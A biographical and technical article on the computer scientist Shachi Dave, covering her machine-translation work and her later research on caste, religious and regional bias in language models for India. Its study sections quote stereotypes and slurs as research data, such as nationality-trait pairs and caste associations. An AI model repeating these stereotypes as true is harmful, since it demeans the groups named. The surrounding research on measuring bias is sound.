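# Shachi Dave: career and work on AI fairness for India

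## Education and career, from machine translation to Google DeepMind

Shachi Dave is a computer scientist in Bengaluru, India. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to understand and produce human language. Her first research was on machine translation between English and Hindi. She then worked at start-ups in the United States, joined Google in about 2008 and became a founding member of the company's research lab in India. Most of her papers since 2022 report tests of whether AI systems treat Indian and other non-Western people and cultures fairly and accurately. Her papers have listed her at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, since November 2025.

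Pham (2021) interviewed Dave for Google's company blog in *Meet the researcher creating more access with language*, the fullest account of her career. Dave, who was born and raised in India, traced her interest to an introductory course in artificial intelligence she took as an undergraduate. The course led to research on machine translation at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, and then to a master's degree in computer science at the University of Southern California. Her Google Research staff page, *Shachi Dave*, confirms the degree. Neither source dates these steps, but her early papers give a rough timeline. She co-authored a conference paper on extracting knowledge from Hindi text, presented in Mumbai in 2000, and a long journal article on translation, published in 2001.

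### Translating through an interlingua

Dave wrote "Interlingua-based English-Hindi Machine Translation and Language Divergence", a 54-page article in the journal *Machine Translation*, with Jignashu Parikh and Pushpak Bhattacharyya. Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, was her co-author again in 2024.

An interlingua is a language-neutral representation of meaning. A translation system can convert the source sentence into the interlingua and then generate the target sentence from it, so neither step depends on the other language. Translating directly from each of India's 22 official languages into every other would take 462 systems, whereas using an interlingua would take only 22 analysers and 22 generators.

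The 2001 paper used the Universal Networking Language (UNL) as its interlingua. The United Nations University in Tokyo had introduced UNL for exchanging information over the internet, and Bhattacharyya explained it for a general audience in PCQuest (2002), an Indian computing magazine. UNL represents each sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, called Universal Words, and the arcs are relations between them, such as agent, object or place. Labels on the concepts carry information such as tense and number.

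*Hindi Generation from Interlingua* (Singh, Dalal and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of the whole route, "John ate rice with a spoon", although it comes from a later IIT Bombay system in which Dave had no part. The main concept in the sentence's graph is "eat", marked as past, with arcs to John as agent, rice as object and spoon as instrument. Each concept also carries a restriction that fixes its sense. Rice, for instance, is specified as a kind of food. Restrictions also separate water the liquid from the act of watering plants, for which Hindi has different expressions.

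To produce Hindi, the system looks up each concept in a dictionary and inflects the words, so that the root *khaa* (eat) becomes *khaaya* (ate). It adds case-marking words, *ne* after the agent and *se* after the instrument. Finally, it orders the words with the verb at the end, producing *jaun ne chammach se chaawal khaaya*, or roughly "John spoon with rice ate".

The 2001 paper is about a harder problem than word order, which linguists call divergence, where two languages use different grammatical constructions for the same meaning. Sinha and Thakur (2005), in *Translation Divergence in English-Hindi MT*, repeat one of the paper's examples. In the English sentence "he entered the room", the room is the direct object of the verb. The Hindi is *vah kamare men pravesh kiya*, word for word "he room in enter did". Hindi needs a word for "in", which the English lacks, and splits "entered" into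 a noun and a verb. A program that swaps words one at a time will get this wrong. An interlingua system has a better chance because its graph records only an act of entering, the person who enters and the room, and the rules for Hindi can supply the rest.

Sinha and Thakur, who worked at IIT Kanpur, were not fully satisfied with this analysis. The 2001 paper had followed the linguist Bonnie Dorr's classification of divergences, and they argued that some of the paper's examples depend on what the dictionary contains. One was "the play is on", which becomes *khel cal rahaa hai*, where a Hindi verb expresses the meaning of "on". If the dictionary instead pairs "on" with the Hindi adjective *caalu*, the result is *khel caalu hai* and the divergence disappears.

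Sinha and Thakur also thought that Dave and her co-authors had dealt only with the obvious difference in word order between the two languages. In Hindi, a word's position can change its meaning. Moving *kyaa* to the front of *aap kyaa khaa rahe hain* ("what are you eating?") gives *kyaa aap khaa rahe hain* ("are you eating?"). They described all the work on English–Hindi divergence up to then, including their own, as only a beginning.

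The other difficulty was the amount of work required. By September 2002, according to PCQuest, the IIT Bombay group had a Hindi dictionary of 70,000 entries and about 17,500 rules, of which about 5,000 were for analysing English, 6,000 for analysing Hindi and 6,500 for generating Hindi. Building 44 components instead of 462 systems does reduce the work, but each component on this scale takes years to build. Bhattacharyya expected commercial use across the internet within a couple of years. The field instead turned to systems that learn from large amounts of text, and Dave's later work belongs to that tradition.

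### Start-ups, Search and Assistant

Dave told Pham that after her master's degree she worked at several American start-ups that used NLP and machine learning. *Noun sense induction using web search results*, a short paper by Udani, Dave and colleagues (2005), probably dates from this period. It presented an algorithm that identifies a noun's different meanings by grouping the web pages returned by a search for it. The algorithm needs no dictionary, labelled examples or preset number of meanings. It also found senses in current use that dictionaries lacked, though the results were preliminary and the dataset small.

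In January 2021 Dave had been at Google for "over 12 years", which means she joined in about 2008. She said that she had wanted hard problems, and that Google had the computing power and the reputation for solving them at scale. She worked on Google Search and later on Assistant, the company's voice assistant. She told Pham that she had helped launch local features, such as getting Assistant to play the song a person asks for. She later moved back to India to take on more research and leadership, though Pham does not give the year. Dave also mentored other women engineers at Google, and she said that women peers and other allies had supported her through difficult situations as a member of an underrepresented group.

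Dave's entry in dblp, a standard bibliography of computer science, lists nothing between the 2005 paper and March 2021. She was doing product work at Google for most of that gap, which is the most likely explanation for it, since engineers who improve a search engine usually release their results as changes to the product. The bibliography also omits the Mumbai conference paper of 2000, so it may be missing others.

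### Language models at the India lab

Dave resumed publishing at the India lab, where she joined the natural language understanding group. The lab's mission, according to Google Research's *India research lab*, is to combine fundamental advances in computer science with work on large problems for India and for Google. One such problem in language research was that Google's voice and text products worked much better in English than in most Indian languages. The company's research had also found that many Indian users mix English with their native language when they use these products.

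MuRIL, short for Multilingual Representations for Indian Languages, is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, which developers can adapt to classify or generate language. Dave was one of 14 authors of the paper that introduced it in March 2021, and Partha Talukdar was listed last. Multilingual models of the time typically covered a hundred or more languages, and Indian languages made up only a small share of their training text and vocabulary. The MuRIL team trained only on Indian languages and English. They also trained the model on pairs of matching documents. Some pairs were translations, and others contained the same text in its native script and in Latin letters, which many Indians use to type Hindi or Tamil on a phone. The pairs provided direct evidence of which words correspond across languages and scripts.

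In *Parameter-Efficient Finetuning for Robust Continual Multilingual Learning* (2023), Badola, Dave and Talukdar studied what happens when a multilingual model is updated in stages and each batch of new training data covers only some of its languages. The model improved in the languages of the latest batch and a few closely related ones, but got markedly worse in all the others. For a company that serves dozens of languages, a fix for Hindi users could therefore degrade the product for speakers of a language that nobody was checking.

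Their remedy, LAFT-URIEL, adjusts only a small part of the model at each update and uses linguistic knowledge to decide how much of what the model learns should be shared between languages. It cut the average loss in the languages that still got worse by 78 percent, so that a drop of five points, for example, would shrink to about one. According to the published abstract, which is the safer source, an additional 25 percent of the task languages improved after an update, but according to the version on Dave's staff page, the number of languages that improved rose by 25 percent. For a model with 40 languages, 8 of which would have improved anyway, the first wording means ten more languages and the second means two.

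A second project, closely connected with Assistant, dealt with the shortage of training data. Before a voice assistant can act on a request, it has to convert the sentence into a structured command, which might specify that the action is to play music and the artist is Lata Mangeshkar. This is called semantic parsing. Systems learn it from examples that people have labeled by hand, and most of those examples are in English. The usual shortcut for other languages is to run the English examples through a translation service and train on the output. That works poorly for languages with few human translations for the service to learn from, and it can also fail when the requests do not resemble the general-purpose text the service was trained on.

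In *Bootstrapping Multilingual Semantic Parsers using Large Language Models* (2023), Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues replaced the translation service with a large language model. They gave the model a few translated examples and asked it to translate the rest the same way. They tested the approach on MTOP and MASSIVE, two public benchmarks for comparing AI systems. Parsers trained on the new data beat a strong baseline, trained on conventionally translated data, in 41 of 50 languages. Dave was the fourth of six authors.

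Both papers first appeared as preprints in the autumn of 2022, and their results describe the models of that time. Language models have since improved so much that the figure of 41 out of 50 is now of historical interest, but the idea of using a language model to produce training data for languages that lack it has lasted. Dave is also listed as an author on the technical report for PaLM 2, the language model that Google released in 2023. The author list is very long, and her place on it is evidence that she contributed but not of what she did.

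### Her current affiliation

Dave's Google Research staff page is out of date. As of late November 2026, it still listed her as a software engineer in the Natural Language Understanding group at Google Research India. The page is undated, but the most recent work on it is from 2024.

Her two newer papers list Google DeepMind instead. TALES, a study of how language models portray Indian cultures in stories, came out as a preprint in November 2025. CURVE, a benchmark for understanding long videos from different cultures, followed in January 2026. Both are in the csauthors bibliography, whose *Shachi Dave* page counts at least 19 papers by her between 2001 and 2026. Authors state their affiliation when they prepare a paper, so these two are better evidence of hers than a staff page that nobody seems to have revised for a year or more.

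She was at the India lab when Pham interviewed her in January 2021 and at Google DeepMind by November 2025, but no public announcement narrows down when the change happened. She may not have changed jobs in the ordinary sense, because both organisations are part of Google, and a company can move a whole team from one to the other.

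## The turn to fairness: testing language models for Indian biases

Dave spoke publicly about bias well before she published on it. In January 2021 she told Pham that people generate most of the data used to train AI systems, so the data tends to carry their prejudices. She said, "I look for systematic ways to remove these biases," but didn't describe any of them.

Dave said more about access. She had watched friends, relatives and strangers struggle with technology that did not work in their language. Her example was a shop owner in a village in Telangana, in southern India, who is most comfortable speaking Telugu and goes online for the first time with a phone. If the phone works in spoken Telugu, the shop owner can use it to order stock or advertise her services. Dave also mentioned people who cannot read or write, and people whose cheap phones may not run software that works well on expensive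 ones. She talked about products and their users and did not mention wider risks from AI.

None of this explains why Dave later made fairness her main subject. She gave the interview 20 months before her first fairness paper and offered no reason in it for such a move. In March 2021, the month Dave and her co-authors released MuRIL, five other Google researchers presented the study that her 2022 papers build on.

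### The 2021 interview study

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 experts who worked with marginalised Indian communities. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, and the others included lawyers, economists, sociologists and a journalist. The team also read policy documents and press coverage of AI systems in use in India.

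They concluded that research on algorithmic fairness relies on assumptions that fit American conditions, such as that each record in a dataset corresponds to one person. In India, women often borrowed phones, so one account could mix several people's behaviour, and male heads of household often answered surveys on behalf of women. Half the population had no internet access at the time and left little data. Interviewees also worried about safety apps that let users mark dangerous areas. The mostly middle-class users tended to mark the neighbourhoods of Dalits (the communities that the caste system ranks lowest), Muslims and slum dwellers. Police who relied on the resulting scores might then patrol those areas more heavily.

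The study listed the social divisions that matter in India and the clues from which a computer system can infer them. A surname can indicate caste or religion, and so can spending on beef or pork. Dave's team started from this list.

Sambasivan and colleagues also warned that adjusting models to Indian conditions "can be window dressing" if the people who build AI remain remote from the people it affects. This warning applies to the work that followed. One interviewee described villagers whose welfare payments stop after a central server makes a decision. They do not know what went wrong or whom to ask, and making the model less biased would not give them that information.

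### Four collaborators

Dave wrote both of her 2022 fairness papers with the same four people, all then at Google Research. The counts of shared papers below come from her dblp entry as of mid-January 2026. A preprint and its published version count as one paper, and the PaLM 2 report is not included.

Vinodkumar Prabhakaran has written eight papers with Dave, more than any of the other three. He co-wrote the 2021 interview study and had also helped create the substitution method and the collection of Indian English sentences that the team used in its tests.

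Sunipa Dev co-wrote seven papers with Dave. She studied bias in language technology for her doctorate at the University of Utah and then, at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed non-binary people about language models (Catahan, 2022, *Reducing gender-based harms in AI with Sunipa Dev*). By June 2022 she was working with social scientists, charities and local communities in India to find out which biases people there recognised. She had already helped measure caste and religious bias in Hindi (Malik, Dev and colleagues, 2022, *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*).

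Partha Talukdar co-wrote five papers with Dave, including both fairness papers and three from multilingual projects during her time in the language understanding group, one of which was MuRIL. Shaily Bhatt, the first author of both fairness papers, co-wrote three papers with Dave. Bhatt graduated from BITS Pilani, an Indian university, in 2021 and was a pre-doctoral researcher in the same group as Dave, according to her profile on the conference talk site Underline, *Shaily Bhatt*.

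### Swapping one group for another

The main paper, *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), begins with the axes of disparity, the social divisions along which people in India are treated unequally. Two are specific to India: caste, an inherited social rank, and region, which covers identities such as Gujarati or Bengali. The others are gender, religion, disability, and gender identity and sexual orientation, which exist everywhere but take particular forms in India. Class, which was on the 2021 list, is not included.

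The team then tested whether a model's output changes when only the group changes. They took a sentence such as "Gujarati people love food", replaced the identity term to get "Kashmiri people love food", and ran both versions through a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. A fair program should give both the same score. If the score falls whenever a particular group appears, the program associates that group's name with something negative. They used 357 sentences for region, 1,050 for caste and 1,200 for religion.

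*Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022), a short companion paper, summarised the results. Scores moved in a negative direction for the caste terms "Dalit" and "OBC", the official abbreviation for a broad group of other disadvantaged castes, and for the religious term "Muslim". Among regions, scores were more negative for southern states such as Andhra Pradesh and Telangana and for north-eastern states such as Mizoram and Manipur.

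The program was the default sentiment model on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. It is a small English model that its developers had tuned on American film reviews, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems. It was still a sensible choice, because developers who use the site's software to score sentiment get this model unless they name another. A company that used it to sort customer complaints could treat a message as angrier because the writer mentioned being Dalit. The test cannot show where the association came from. A state's name might score badly because of prejudice, or because news about the state is often about conflict, but the company would treat the customer the same way in either case.

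### Names, dialect and stereotypes

The paper compares MuRIL, the model for Indian languages that Dave and Talukdar had helped build, with mBERT, an earlier multilingual model, using a measure of gender bias called DisCo. To apply it, researchers put men's and women's names into sentences with a blank, let the model fill the blank, and check whether it supplies some words significantly more often for one gender.

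MuRIL, the Indian model, looked less biased than mBERT on the standard test, which uses American names, but more biased when the test used Indian names. This is probably because a model can attach a gender stereotype only to a name it recognises as male or female, and MuRIL's training data contained far more Indian names than mBERT's.

A separate group that included Pushpak Bhattacharyya, Dave's co-author from 2001, later found something similar by another method. Their paper, *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely models associate men's names with careers and women's names with family. In both English and Hindi, the association was stronger in MuRIL and IndicBERT, another model for Indian languages, than in the more general models they tested. Whether MuRIL counts as biased about gender depends a good deal on the test, though. It did much better on pairs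 of sentences that differed only in gender, where it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version 53 percent of the time in English and 54 percent in Hindi (50 would mean no preference).

Dave's team also tested whether dialect affects a model's output even when no group is mentioned, by comparing sentences that contain features of Indian English with versions that lack them. The companion paper lists dialect among the things they analysed, but its highlights all concern identity terms, names and stereotypes.

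To learn which stereotypes Indians themselves recognise, the team paired identity terms for regions and religions with traits and asked six annotators whether each pair was a stereotype in Indian society. They then looked for the pairs in Wikipedia, in a collection of English writing from Indian sources, and in the language models MuRIL and mBERT. In both the text and the models, associations were stronger for the pairs that the annotators had recognised. Sahoo and colleagues noted that the regional associations agree with those the researcher de Souza documented in 1977, which suggests that some of these stereotypes are older than the internet text the models learned from.

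Six people are very few for a country of 1.4 billion, where a stereotype common in one state may be unknown in another. The labels also leave out caste, even though caste had produced some of the clearest results in the substitution test. The stereotype data is in English, which only about a tenth of Indians understand, according to an estimate cited by Sambasivan and colleagues. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that it was hard to find annotators with first-hand experience of marginalised groups. The larger stereotype datasets that Dave worked on next were partly a response to the shortage.

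### An agenda, and an argument about values

Both papers propose the same three-part research programme, covering society, technology and values. They call it recontextualization, which means rebuilding fairness tests around a society's own divisions, languages and values instead of importing Western tests.

In the part on society, Bhatt and colleagues asked researchers to involve marginalised people in making the tests and to collect language data from communities with little presence online. They warned that the usual filters for "low-quality" text in training data may remove these communities' dialects too. They also wanted tests for people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, such as Dalit women.

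The technological concern is the gap between languages. Most tools for measuring bias exist only in English, and nobody knew how bias moves between languages inside a multilingual model. A correction in one language might worsen bias in another. Dave and Talukdar had already seen a similar problem in their work on model updates.

In the part on values, Bhatt and colleagues argued that researchers usually take their idea of fairness from Western philosophy, including John Rawls's theory of how a just society distributes its goods, whereas fairness in India is rooted in repairing past wrongs. As evidence, they cited reservations, India's quotas in colleges and government jobs for Dalits, tribal communities and other disadvantaged groups.

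The two can conflict. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants compete for 100 college places, and 50 of them belong to a disadvantaged community. Under a common fairness measure called equal opportunity, qualified people in every group must have the same chance of admission, here 10 percent, so the community would receive five places. If the college reserves 15 places for the community, 30 percent of its qualified applicants get in, compared with about 9 percent of everyone else. Software that checks for equal opportunity would report the quota as a bias, and an engineer who removed that bias would undo a policy that the constitution permits.

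So the argument works against that measure, but it is less convincing as a contrast between India and the West. Rawls accepted inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, a principle that a defender of reservations could easily use. The Indian constitution both guarantees equality before the law and allows reservations. Sambasivan and colleagues, who also argued for an Indian approach, acknowledged that the United States has its own history of quotas. They also pointed out that economists already study how to match applicants to places when some are reserved, so a designer can build a quota into an algorithm from the start.

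The 2022 work's substitution test is also in tension with its argument about values. The test assumes equal treatment, because it counts any change in score as a fault when the group changes. For sentiment and stereotypes that seems right in India as much as anywhere, since no policy of redress requires a program to rate sentences about Brahmins and Dalits differently. The argument about values matters for systems that allocate scarce places, jobs or loans, and the team did not test any of those. They recommended that researchers working on such decisions consider how a fairness measure would interact with reservations.

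### Project Bindi

Google turned a very similar agenda into a corporate project within weeks. Sapna Chadha, a marketing vice president, announced Project Bindi at the company's annual India event in New Delhi on 19 December 2022. The name stands for Bias Interventions for Natural Language Processing and Data in the Indian Context, according to Business Today's *Google doing best to make tech equitable, inclusive for women* (2022). Chadha said the project would take account of societal context, technological gaps, and local culture and norms, the three parts of the papers' agenda in the same order. It aimed to find and reduce unfairness in publicly available language models, according to Inc42's *Google Launches ‘Project Bindi’ To Counter Social Biases In AI Models* (2022).

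Google's own post about the event does not use the name. In *Google for India 2022*, Gupta (2022) wrote that the company would do more to reduce gender bias and other discrimination relevant to India, and that it planned to make its models open source. He also announced a $1 million grant for a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras.

That centre, CeRAI, organised a meeting with Google in Bengaluru on 9 and 10 October 2023. The programme on Google Research's *BiNDI Summit 2023* (2023) included talks on recent work and sessions on involving communities and testing systems that handle many languages or images. The announcements of Project Bindi do not name Dave. Her papers set out the ideas first, but this does not establish that she helped run the project.

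### Later tests on newer models

Other researchers have since filled several of the gaps in the 2022 data. Sahoo and colleagues added caste and Hindi. They used ChatGPT and a related model to generate traits for each group, kept those that at least two of three annotators recognised as stereotypes, and produced 800 sentence pairs in each language. Because Hindi uses the same word, *vah*, for "he" and "she", pairs that differed only in the pronoun became identical in translation, so the team wrote "a man" and "a woman" instead. Almost all the models they tested associated upper castes with more pleasant words than lower castes.

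On the whole, their sentence pairs showed more bias in English than in Hindi. Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, reported the opposite tendency. They put 49,108 test items into each of eight languages, including Tamil, Odia and Assamese, and often found stronger bias in the Indian languages than in English. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so they do not settle whether bias is worse in English or in Indian languages, but they do show that results in English are a poor guide to results in other languages.

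The closest successor to the 2022 tests is INDIC-BIAS, a benchmark that Nawale, Khan and colleagues presented in *FairI Tales* (2025). Dave was not involved, although co-author Danish Pruthi later wrote a paper with her. INDIC-BIAS covers 85 identities: 24 castes, 12 religious groups, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. The team asked 22 people from different communities to list the stereotypes they knew, and five sociologists reviewed the lists.

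The team tested 14 language models in three ways. In the first, the model gets two versions of an event, such as a Hindu man or a Muslim man caught picking pockets, and picks the more plausible one. In the second, it has to choose between two people when nothing in the story favours either, for example by guessing which of two candidates won a scholarship. In the third, the model writes a longer text, such as advice to an employee who keeps arriving late, and a separate model checks whether the answer is as good for one group as for another.

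Nawale and colleagues measured bias by ranking the groups on how often models picked them for good events and for bad ones, then subtracting the good-event rank from the bad-event rank. A group ranked 3rd for bad events and 20th for good ones would score −17, a strong negative bias. Dalits and other marginalised castes had negative scores, while Brahmins had positive ones. When the event was a crime, models picked Dalits in nearly 70 percent of comparisons and Brahmins in fewer than 35 percent. Across all the tasks, models matched groups with their stereotypes more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

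The 2022 finding on caste has therefore held up well in much larger models and under a different kind of test. The finding on region has only partly held up. People from the north-east again did badly, but the other groups that stood out came from the northern and eastern states of Bihar, Haryana and Jharkhand, whereas the earlier test had singled out the south. The pattern for religion was different again, with the larger religions and sects tending to score negatively while Buddhists, Jains and Sufis did well.

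These figures partly reflect how the questions were asked. The best response to most of them is to refuse, and the models differed widely in how often they did. When asked which of two castes was more likely to be involved in a negative event, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 90 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro less than 8 percent. In a smaller trial with four models, refusals rose when the researchers offered "none of the above" as an answer. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first helped one of them considerably but did little or nothing for the others. A model that picks the Dalit suspect when it has to choose has still learned a prejudice, but it might not show it in an ordinary conversation.

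All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind the current ones. Even *Inspect India Evals*, a July 2026 comparison of five open-weight models, includes some that old. It also shows how a single score can mislead. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 83.1 percent on the study's India Fairness Index, the average of four tests, with 100 percent on three and 32.5 percent on the fourth.

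## Asking people which stereotypes exist

In the 2022 study, the six annotators could confirm or reject a pair such as "Tamilian" and "mathematician", but they could not add a stereotype that the researchers had left out. In 2023 Dave and her colleagues tried two solutions. For one dataset, they used language models to generate pairs of a group and a trait, and annotators in many countries judged them. For the other, students in India wrote down the stereotypes they knew.

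Akshita Jha of Virginia Tech was the first author of the paper on the language-model method, which she worked on while at Google Research. She wrote three papers with Dave in 2023 and 2024, all about stereotypes.

### A model proposes, annotators judge

Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) began *SeeGULL* with 100 known stereotypes about nationalities. They showed a language model two at a time, for example that Germans are practical and that the British are domineering, and had it continue the list. Three models, PaLM, GPT-3 and T0, produced 80,977 different pairs of a group and a trait, including some about Indian and American states.

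Some of this output was noise. The team gave each pair a salience score, which is high when a trait comes up often for one country and rarely for others in the same region. They kept the top 1,000 pairs for each of eight world regions, and three annotators living in the region judged whether people commonly hold the opinion in each pair, regardless of whether they agreed with it themselves. For every region except North America, three more annotators who identified with the region but lived in North America also judged these pairs.

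The pair "Indian" and "smell bad" had a salience score of 4.07, compared with 16.1 for "Italian" and "gangsters". None of the three annotators in South Asia labelled the Indian pair a stereotype, but all three in North America did. Other annotators rated the trait by itself on a scale from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive), giving it an average of 2.6. The dataset therefore includes an insult that Indians face abroad and that a panel living in India would have rejected.

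The 2.6 is a score for the trait alone, so it is the same for Turks, Mexicans and Moroccans. The paper is also unclear about who gave the ratings. The annotators were in North America according to the main text but in India according to the appendix, and people in India might well have judged this insult differently.

SeeGULL has 7,750 stereotypes about 179 national groups, while the largest earlier dataset in the team's comparison had 1,366. But each stereotype needed a vote from only one of three annotators to be included, and all three agreed on just 1,171.

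There were also only 89 annotators, spread across 16 countries, and 44 of them lived in the United States. Only three lived in sub-Saharan Africa, all in Kenya, and someone in Kenya may have little idea what Ghanaians think of Togolese. Yet at least two of three annotators accepted 739 pairs for that region, more than for any other. Jha and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had a limited view of the world, and they released every individual label so that users could set a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold helps where annotators disagreed, but it doesn't add the views of people who weren't asked.

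The annotators also saw only stereotypes that a model had proposed, and the starting examples influenced those proposals. Although SeeGULL was meant to look beyond the West, all 100 examples drew on Western opinions. Seventy came from a 1951 UNESCO study of people in eight Western countries, and the other 30 from StereoSet, whose contributors all lived in the United States. The team accepted that different examples could have produced different stereotypes, and wrote that SeeGULL was no replacement for working directly with communities.

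The team tested models with questions such as whether "An Italian person bought a coat" follows from "A seductive person bought a coat". It does not, so a model that predicts it does has probably relied on a stereotype. ELECTRA, a model from 2020, made this mistake on 21.5 percent of the SeeGULL items, compared with 10.2 percent of StereoSet's pairs and 3.5 percent of random ones. The older ELMo made it on 42.7 percent of the SeeGULL items but also on 36 percent of the random pairs, so most of its mistakes probably came from general errors in inference rather than stereotypes.

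### A survey of Indian students

In *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Dev, Goyal and colleagues collected stereotypes by surveying students, without using a model. They surveyed students at public universities, where government quotas bring in a wider mix of castes and incomes. In each of four regions (north, east, west and south), they sent 100 surveys to an urban university and 100 to a suburban one, and they received 655 usable responses in total.

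The survey explained what a stereotype is and gave examples such as "Jains are vegetarian". It then asked each student for 5 to 15 stereotypes, each split into a group and a trait. Students did not have to say whether they believed them. Each student received 1,000 rupees.

The resulting dataset, SPICE, has more than 2,000 stereotypes. At least 476 are about gender, 327 about regions and states, 165 about religion and 121 about caste, which the 2022 labels had left out. The students named about 500 groups that were missing from the 2022 dataset and SeeGULL, which covered 27 Indian groups between them. Some of these groups combined identities, such as Muslim women, who students said were stereotyped as oppressed. Other answers were very local. Only two students, both at the suburban university in the south, linked the Mangala caste with barbers.

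The team used SeeGULL's ratings to estimate how offensive the stereotypes were. The average was 2.33 for Dalits and −0.74 for Brahmins, and 2.71 for Muslims and −0.5 for Hindus. These averages cover only 217 of the roughly 1,400 traits in SPICE, because SeeGULL had no ratings for the rest. Several Indian slurs were among the unrated traits, so the real gap between groups is probably wider.

The students were a more varied group than six annotators, but they did not represent India well. More than 92 percent were aged 18 to 24. Only about 65 came from the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for Dalits and tribal communities. The survey did not reach the north-east, whose people had fared badly in the 2022 tests. It offered video instructions in Hindi as well as English but collected answers only in English.

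Dev and colleagues replied that most language models used in India worked in English, so English safeguards were needed most urgently. They also regarded the survey as a trial of the method, and cleaning free-text answers by hand was already hard in one language. They left other ages, regions and languages to later work. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues have since carried out a community-driven evaluation of language models for India in 11 languages.

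Publishing such a list can do harm. Someone could use it to write abuse aimed at a particular caste, and SeeGULL's scores would help them pick the most offensive items. Dev and colleagues acknowledged that people might misuse the data and asked users to read a document on its intended purpose. They also promised "appropriate guardrails for access", though their paper gives a GitHub address for the dataset. They argued for sharing it because many of these stereotypes are unknown outside India, and developers elsewhere could let a model repeat them without noticing.

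### Scale and reach

Dev, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Building Stereotype Repositories with Complementary Approaches for Scale and Depth*, argued that researchers should use both methods. SeeGULL produced about 87 stereotypes for each annotator, compared with about three for each student in the survey, but the survey covered castes and overlapping identities that the models had not proposed. SeeGULL also includes what people abroad say about Indians, which a survey in India would probably miss.

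The survey team gave four models, the newest from 2020, the same kind of test as in SeeGULL. With only the regional stereotypes from the 2022 dataset and SeeGULL, the models drew the stereotypical conclusion in 6.2 to 9.1 percent of cases. Adding the stereotypes from the survey raised the range to 10.7 to 16 percent. The team presented this as bias that earlier tests had missed, which is a reasonable reading. But such scores also depend on which stereotypes are tested, since the figure for one model, XLNet, more than doubled although the model had not changed.

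The models did worse on caste, with 25 to 32 percent, but some of that may come from what the words mean. For example, every model accepted the pair "Baniya" and "trader", and the caste name literally means trader.

### Twenty languages

In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) repeated the SeeGULL method in 20 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Marathi. They prompted the model PaLM 2 in each language, and three annotators in the relevant country judged each pair of group and attribute. Some languages were covered in two countries, such as Bengali in India and Bangladesh, and had annotators in both, which made 23 combinations of language and country. The dataset has 25,861 stereotypes about 1,190 groups.

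Translating SeeGULL would have missed most of these stereotypes. Of the 9,251 about nationalities, only 949, about a tenth, were also in the English dataset. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because the team counted only exact matches after translation, so "stingy" and "miserly" would count as different traits.

People who share a language may still know different stereotypes. The team compared 1,138 Portuguese pairs that annotators had judged in both Brazil and Portugal. At least two of the three annotators recognised 74.6 percent of the pairs in Brazil and 45.4 percent in Portugal. With so few people judging each pair, some of that difference may come from the individual annotators rather than the countries.

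The team also gave four models 4,600 multiple-choice questions. One question described a person as "orderly" and asked whether the person was Bahraini, Japanese, Mozambican or Somali. The model could also answer that it was unsure.

| Model | Chose the stereotype, original language | Chose the stereotype, English translation |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 61.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.0% | 33.6% |
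| Gemini Pro | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.0% | 15.3% |

A test in English would have understated the problem for three of the four models. Random guessing would pick the stereotype 25 percent of the time, so Mixtral's result is hard to interpret without knowing how often its answer was "unsure". All four models are now several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest.

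### Stereotypes in sentences

A list of pairs is also a crude way to search text. The survey team had counted Wikipedia sentences that contained both terms in a pair, and found 646 with "Muslim" and "terrorist". But such a sentence can deny the stereotype or have nothing to do with it.

In *GeniL*, Davani, Venkatesh and three colleagues, including Dave, measured how often this happens (2024). They took pairs from SeeGULL Multilingual and collected more than 50,000 sentences containing them from web text in nine languages, including Hindi and Bengali. Three annotators decided whether each sentence generalized about a group and, if so, whether it promoted the generalization or only mentioned it. "As French they must be rude" promotes one, and "people think the French are very rude" mentions one. "My French friends think I am rude" does neither.

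On average, only 5.9 percent of the sentences made a generalization, from 1.9 percent in Hindi to 8.7 percent in Bengali. Counting pairs would therefore overstate stereotyping more than tenfold. Dividing every count by the same number would not correct this, because the rate differed widely between groups. The finding weakens some of the team's earlier evidence, including the Wikipedia counts, but it does not affect the tests in which models had to choose an answer.

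The team also trained programs to find generalizations automatically. The best overall score was 58.7 out of 100, on a measure that combines how many generalizations a program finds with how often it is right when it flags one. The score for Bengali was below 20. Adding machine translations of the English training examples helped little or not at all overall, but examples labelled by native speakers helped a great deal. Even a perfect program of this kind would miss a stereotype spread over two sentences, such as "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!"

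### Stereotypes in pictures

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) used SeeGULL to test a text-to-image model, an AI system that makes a picture from a written description. Because a picture cannot show every trait, three annotators first went through SeeGULL's 1,994 traits and agreed on 385 that were visual, such as "sombrero".

The image model Stable Diffusion v1.4 made 15 images for each of 135 nationalities from plain prompts such as "a photo of an Indian person". Annotators, who were not told the nationality, chose the traits they could see in each image from a list that mixed stereotypes of that nationality with an equal number of random visual traits. The stereotypical traits were three times as likely to appear as the random ones. In images of Bangladeshis, annotators chose "poor" about half the times it was listed.

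Changing the prompt did not always change the images much. Images for "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those for "a poor Bangladeshi person", whereas rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, images from a neutral prompt were closer to those from a stereotypical prompt than to those from a non-stereotypical one.

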